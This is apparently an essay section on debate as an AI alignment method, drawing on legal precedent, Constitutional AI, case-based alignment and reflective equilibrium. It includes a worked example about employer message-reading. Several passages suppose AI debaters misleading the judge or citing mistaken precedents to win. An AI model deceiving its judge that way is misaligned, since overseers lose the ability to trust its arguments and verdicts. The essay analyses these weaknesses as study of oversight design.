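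Adding the record raised average accuracy by 0.9 to 3.6 percentage points, depending on the model. It helped most when the majority started with a wrong answer. In those cases, one group of models answered 29% of economics questions correctly with the record and 18% without it.

Jin and colleagues warn that a memory built from systematically mistaken debates could reinforce a wrong consensus, and they recommend auditing it before any important use. An answer key protected their own system by showing which past answers were right, but questions of value have no answer key. If a debater misled the judge, a system that treated the judge's verdicts as correct would record the debate as a success and rate that debater as reliable.

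None of these systems has a human judge. LlamaGuard assesses the responses in RedDebate, and the other two experiments compare the models' answers with an answer key. People might use a record differently, for instance by sticking to an earlier verdict because it was their own.

### How courts use rules and precedents

Courts use written rules and published reasons to keep decisions reasonably consistent across thousands of cases and many different judges. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Nicholas Caputo draws on three legal theorists who explain how this works but disagree about whether rules, principles or past cases matter most.

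H. L. A. Hart's best-known example is a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule clearly applies to a car, but less clearly to a bicycle or a toy car. Hart thought such gaps were unavoidable, because lawmakers can't foresee every situation and don't know in advance what they would want in each one. When the rule is unclear, the judge has to choose based on the rule's aims. If a court decides that bicycles count as vehicles, later judges have one less choice to make, and the rule becomes more precise as these decisions accumulate.

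Hart also thought examples are not enough without rules. If a father takes off his hat in church and tells his son to copy him, the boy can't tell whether it matters which hand he uses. An AI system that learns values only from verdicts has a similar problem. Suppose the judge, Carol, rules that a hospital may not read a nurse's emails. Unless she gives a reason, the system can't tell whether the verdict depended on the person's job, the type of message or the lack of evidence.

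Ronald Dworkin set two tests for a judge's decision. It must fit the most important past cases, and it must rest on a principle that shows the law as a whole in its best moral light. A judge using his method thinks of several principles that could settle the case, discards those that conflict with too many precedents, and picks the most just of the rest. The first test keeps her from simply following her own opinions, and she uses the second to choose when several principles fit the precedents equally well.

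Cass Sunstein doubts that judges need to agree on principles that general. In his account, they compare the new case with earlier ones and look for a narrow reason to treat them alike or differently. People with different moral theories can often agree on the result. For example, two judges may both forbid an employer from reading private messages, one because people have a right to privacy and the other because snooping makes staff miserable. Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorized agreement. If the same holds for debate, a panel could build a consistent record without first settling what its members value most.

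Sunstein himself raises the obvious objection that any two cases are alike in countless ways and different in countless others. A judge needs some idea of which similarities matter, which comparison alone can't provide. But he thinks very general principles are more dangerous. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the US Supreme Court allowed a state to sterilise people against their will. Sunstein argues that the Court started from a broad idea of public welfare without testing it against narrower principles drawn from similar cases.

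### Written constitutions for AI

Caputo compares Dworkin's theory with Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method for training models on written principles. In the first stage, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to the principles. In the second, a model picks which of two answers better follows the principles, and these choices replace human ratings in reinforcement learning.

*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier account by Anthropic, in which the model uses one principle from the list for each critique or comparison. It uses every principle many times during training, but doesn't weigh them all together. Suppose one principle protects privacy, another prevents harm, and they favour opposite answers about staff messages. If the model is equally likely to draw either, two comparisons of the same pair of answers will conflict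 half the time. Training averages these choices, so the balance between privacy and safety depends partly on how often each principle comes up.

Practice has probably changed since then. In 2026, Irving described Anthropic as mostly explaining good behaviour to its models and adding a few strict rules, which suggests less reliance on isolated principles. But any written text leaves some choices to whoever applies it, and Buyl and colleagues tried to measure how many.

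GPT-4o judged which answer better followed each of 21 principles, using two collections of paired answers that people had already compared. The principles came from an earlier public consultation. In 15–20% of pairs, at least two principles conflicted. For example, "Take an aspirin" is the more helpful reply to somebody with a headache, while "See a doctor" better follows a principle about referring people to experts. In many other pairs, neither answer was better under any of the principles.

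Even when the principles agreed on an answer, people had chosen the other one in 28.9% of pairs in one collection and 14–20% in the other. Buyl and colleagues are too harsh in calling such choices arbitrary, because nobody had given these people the 21 principles, and GPT-4o may have misread some of them. Two other AI models, asked only which answer was better, went against the supposed consensus less often than people did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 7–9% of the pairs where it had a preference, and DeepSeek-V3 in 8–16%.

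Training may also fail to pass on a judge's priorities, even when the judge's verdicts are consistent. In the first collection, reward models trained on people's choices ranked 14–21% of pairs of principles in the opposite order from the people. Language models trained with those reward models reversed 44–71% of the pairs, no better than before the training.

Caputo applies Sunstein's ideas to a different method, case-based alignment, which a team at the University of Washington is developing. The team collected legal questions from an online forum and asked experts what would change the best response, such as the user's location or the involvement of children. A language model then varied those details to create new cases, and members of the public judged possible responses. The team hopes that models will learn from these cases as lawyers learn from precedents. The team had not yet trained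 a model this way when Caputo described the work.

Caputo suggests combining the two methods. People would choose principles, then rule on sample cases to show what they meant by those principles. Where people with different principles chose the same result, developers could use that result as a fixed point without settling the deeper disagreement. He says experiments are needed to find out whether this improves alignment.

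### A debate with a record and a principle

The following example shows how debate could use both records and principles, though no one has tested it as a protocol. The judges share one written principle: "An employer may read private messages only to prevent serious harm to people, and only if no milder step would work." They also have a record with two entries.

- **January:** Carol did not allow a phone company to read staff messages to find out who had leaked a launch date. Her reason was that lost sales are not serious harm to people.
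- **April:** Another judge, Dan, allowed a school to read a teacher's messages after a pupil reported threats. His reason was that the pupil was in danger and there was no time for anything else.

The debate follows the usual rules, with three additions. Either debater may cite the principle or an entry in the record. An opponent who thinks an entry doesn't apply must say which difference matters. Carol must follow the entries cited or explain why not, and her verdict and reason then become part of the record.

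In June, a hospital finds its patients' medical records for sale online and wants to read the messages of the 12 employees who had access to the records. Alice argues that it may, and Bob argues that it may not.

Bob cites the January verdict, which was also about a leak. Alice replies that the earlier leak only cost a company money, whereas this one could expose patients to blackmail. She cites the April verdict, which allowed a school to read its employees' messages when people were at risk. Bob agrees that the harm is serious but points out that the school had no time for a milder step. The hospital could first check its log of who opened each patient's file, which nobody has done. Alice can't show that the log would be useless, so Carol rules for Bob.

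Carol records her reason: the harm was serious enough, but the hospital had not tried a milder step. Another hospital that has already tried one, such as checking its log, can then cite the June verdict in its favour. If she had not recorded her reason, the verdict would look like a second ban on reading messages to stop leaks. The debate still depended on one point that Carol could judge, and the record helped the debaters find that point.

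### What a record costs

These rules would also have stopped the company from paying for 30 changes of policy. Carol preferred B (reading suspects' messages) to A (reading nobody's), C (scanning everyone's) to B, and A to C. After her first two verdicts, the record lists B above A and C above B. When Alice proposes returning to A, Bob can point out that this contradicts the record. If Carol follows the record, the company keeps policy C and has spent only two units.

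But the result depends on the order of the debates, so whoever chooses the order can choose the policy. Suppose the company had first compared A with C. Carol would have kept A, then approved a switch to B. The record would then imply that B beats C, so the company would keep B. If it had compared B with C first, and then C with A, it would have ended up with A. Following precedent makes Carol consistent in all three cases.

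A record can also entrench mistakes, because judges who follow a wrong verdict repeat it. Having a panel of judges decide each new question would prevent some of these mistakes, but not errors that its members share.

Debaters can choose which past verdicts to cite, including mistaken ones. If 20 verdicts bear on a question, each with an independent 10% chance of being wrong, there is an 88% chance that at least one is wrong. A dishonest debater will therefore usually have a bad precedent to cite. The honest debater can cite the good ones in reply, but the debate may then turn into a dispute about which case is most similar to the current one. As Sunstein's objection suggests, the record can't settle that dispute by itself, and the judge may favor a persuasive comparison over a relevant one.

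Courts limit these problems by hearing appeals and overruling old decisions, though this can take a long time. The US Supreme Court upheld racial segregation in 1896 and didn't reject it in state schools until 1954. Legal scholars also don't always know which precedents will last. In 1993, Sunstein cited *Roe v. Wade*, which protected abortion rights, as an example of a fixed point in American law, but the court overruled it in 2022.

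In debate, training could slow moral change further. If Carol nearly always follows the record, debaters are rewarded more for citing it than for offering new moral arguments, so they may stop offering them. Mistakes could also spread faster than they do in law. Buyl and colleagues note that legal precedents develop one case at a time, which leaves room for review, while an AI system can repeat a judgement across millions of conversations at once.

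### Adjusting principles and cases to each other

Reflective equilibrium, a method associated with John Rawls, is philosophers' standard account of how to balance principles against judgements about cases. *The Human-AI Reflective Equilibrium*, an online essay, describes it in three steps. A person considers their intuitions about several cases, forms a principle that would explain them, and tests the principle on similar cases. If the principle gives an unacceptable answer, the person revises either the principle or the intuition, and continues until the principle and intuitions fit together.

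Carol could use this method to break her circle of preferences. She preferred scanning everyone's messages (C) to reading only suspects' messages (B) because scanning treats people alike, which suggests the principle that equal treatment makes a search more acceptable. She tests this principle on another case, in which the police search every house in a street instead of the one house they have reason to suspect. That also treats people alike, but she thinks it is worse. She therefore gives up the principle, and with it her preference for C over B. Her other two preferences put the policies in a consistent order: B, then A, then C.

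A principle can also overturn a judgement about a case. If Carol allows employers to read emails but not letters, and can't find any difference that matters, she may change her verdict on emails to fit the principle behind her verdict on letters. Sunstein would usually trust the judgement about the particular case, while Dworkin gives general principles a larger role.

*The Human-AI Reflective Equilibrium* suggests that debate could help, because two AI systems could argue the positions that a person would otherwise have to imagine. Under the ordinary rules, though, a debater has no reason to mention the police search unless doing so helps it win the current debate. Developers could instead hold separate debates about the record. For example, Alice and Bob could each propose one of Carol's three verdicts for her to withdraw, and the winning proposal would change the record for later debates.

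Reaching an equilibrium doesn't prove that the resulting values are right. A prejudiced judge could make her principles and verdicts fit together by keeping the prejudice and giving up whatever conflicts with it. People who start with different intuitions may also settle on different values, and according to the essay, there could be as many equilibria as there are people. One reader commented that even a single person may never reach a lasting equilibrium, because thoughtful people's moral views keep developing. If so, a debate system would need to keep revising its record and principles for as long as people used it.
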